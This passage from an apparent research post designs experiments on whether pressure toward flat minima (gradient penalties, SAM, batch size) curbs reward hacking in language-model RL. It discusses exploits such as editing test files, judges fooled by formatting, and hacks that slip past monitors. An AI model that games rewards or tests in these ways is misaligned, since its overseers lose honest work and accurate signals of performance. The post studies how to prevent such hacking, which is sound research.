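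Researchers could train the same starting model twice, protecting the test file in one run and the puzzle file in the other, so that each run leaves only one exploit available. They could then compare the two exploits without the differences in model size and training between the published examples. Ackermann and colleagues' judge, which rewards odd formatting, would add a third case.

If brittle exploits are sharper than intended policies and sturdy exploits are flatter, averaging across both kinds could show no difference between exploits and intended policies. The useful finding would then be which kinds of exploit a preference for flat regions is likely to rule out.

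### Changing the pressure towards flatness

A difference in sharpness wouldn't show that sharpness affects what training selects. As the large classifier studies showed, a correlation can arise because training settings affect both variables. The same could happen in reinforcement learning if, for example, a high learning rate made policies both sharper and quicker to find exploits. Researchers therefore need to randomly assign runs to different levels of pressure towards flatness and keep the other settings fixed.

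The experiment could vary the pressure by changing the strength of the gradient penalty. In a summarisation experiment, Ackermann and colleagues found that stronger penalties lowered the proxy's loss, and that strong ones could push it below its starting value. But a stronger penalty didn't always give a better model. In tests on Pythia 1B, with one run per setting, the win rates at four increasing strengths were 48.7%, 58.4%, 55.5% and 47.6%. The experiment should therefore use several strengths and check that each one changes the sharpness of the resulting policies.

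The choice of weights to penalize also matters. Ackermann and colleagues left out the embedding and output layers when they perturbed the model. At the best strength, including them reduced the win rate from 58.4% to 49.1%. The sharpness measurement should cover the same weights as the penalty, or it may miss the change the penalty made.

SAM is a second way to vary the pressure toward flat minima, and its radius sets the strength. It needs a control run that perturbs the weights in a random direction, scaled to change the outputs as much as SAM's perturbation does. If the control reduces hacking just as much, SAM's search for the steepest direction isn't responsible for the reduction.

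Batch size is the least reliable option. Smaller batches add noise, which may favour flat regions, but they also give each sampled hack more influence. *Steering RL Training* describes a run in which a monitor removed more than half of the responses. The few hacks it missed then dominated the updates, and hacking took over. If hacking changes when batch size changes, either effect could be the cause.

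If hacks always earn 1, two runs with the same return can differ in exploit frequency only if their honest pass rates differ. For example, a run whose honest attempts pass 40% of the time earns a return of 0.7 only when exactly half its responses are hacks. A run with 25% hacks and an honest pass rate of 60% also earns 0.7, but its true return is 0.45, compared with 0.2 for the first run. A convincing comparison should therefore measure true return at a given proxy return and report exploit frequency next to it.

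The cleanest version of the test gives both behaviours exactly the same reward on every problem, so the reward gives training no reason to prefer either. Runs could start from policies that hack 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. If the flatness of the end points matters, extra pressure should move all three groups towards the same end. If the pressure only makes it harder to cross the steep regions between the two behaviours, runs should tend to stay near the end where they began. Most experiments start every run from an honest model, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

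A convincing comparison would also need more than three runs per condition, because hacking can differ sharply between runs. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs with a monitor ended either with no hacking or with hacking at 40–60%. Even if all three ordinary runs hacked and none of the three flattened runs did, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would give a p-value of 0.1. With ten runs per condition, ten hacking runs against five would give about 0.03. The paper's significance tests compared scores problem by problem after averaging over three runs, so they provide less evidence about how a fourth run would turn out.

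### Widening the reward gap

If flatness pressure works when hacks and the intended policy earn the same reward, the next step is to find out how large a reward gap it can overcome. Researchers can set the reward for hacks 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 above the intended policy's pass rate, and train with and without the pressure at each setting. Problems that the intended policy solves about half the time leave room for all four increases. Flatness stops mattering at the gap where the runs with and without the pressure no longer differ, at least for that exploit and length of training.

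Giving full marks at random has another advantage at this stage. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which would often cancel the size of the gap if the rewards were fixed amounts. Giving full marks more often keeps the gap visible. Ackermann and colleagues avoided the division by using a variant called Dr. GRPO.

Researchers with LLC estimates can also test the free energy formula. If the intended policy has the lower LLC, doubling the reward gap should make the switch happen after slightly less than half as many trajectories. A different pattern would count against using the formula to predict training, even if the formula ranks the policies correctly.

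Harder problems also widen the gap. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never hacked on standard tasks hacked more on harder versions. But harder problems need longer or more exact solutions, which could also make the intended policy sharper. Changing the reward instead avoids this problem because the task stays the same.

The starting model should produce hacks at the same rate in every setting. Khalifa and colleagues varied this rate indirectly by making hacks 5%, 10% or 20% of a fixed set of 2,000 fine-tuning examples. In one Llama model, hacking reached about 80% in all three cases, but at different speeds. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19% when hacks made up 5% of the examples, and at 45–52% when they made up 10% or 20%. All the runs had the same reward, so a difference in starting rates could be mistaken for an effect of the gap.

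### What each result would support

In the table, "sharper" and "flatter" mean a consistent difference across seeds and KL values, and "equal" means the measurements are precise enough to rule out a difference large enough to matter. The pressure "works" if it raises the true return at a given proxy return, and raises it more than the random-direction control does.

| Exploit compared with intended policy | Does flatness pressure work? | What this would support | What it would not support |
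|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison, because the intended policy is not an optimum | Either | Under this reward, training has a direct route to the exploit | Any claim about which basin is wider |
| Sharper | Yes | Premise 3 for this exploit, and flatness as a likely reason that the method works | Protection against other exploits or larger reward gaps |
| Sharper | No | Premise 3 for this exploit, but not step 4 | The claim that stronger pressure or a smaller gap would also fail |
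| Equal | Yes | Using the method in similar settings | Flatness of the exploit as the explanation |
| Equal | No | Rejecting the flat-minima argument for this exploit | Rejecting it for more brittle exploits |
| Flatter | Yes | The method helps for another reason, such as steep ground between the policies | Relying on it once a policy already hacks |
| Flatter | No, or hacking increases | Avoiding flatness pressure where similar exploits are possible | The claim that ordinary training finds exploits because they are flat |
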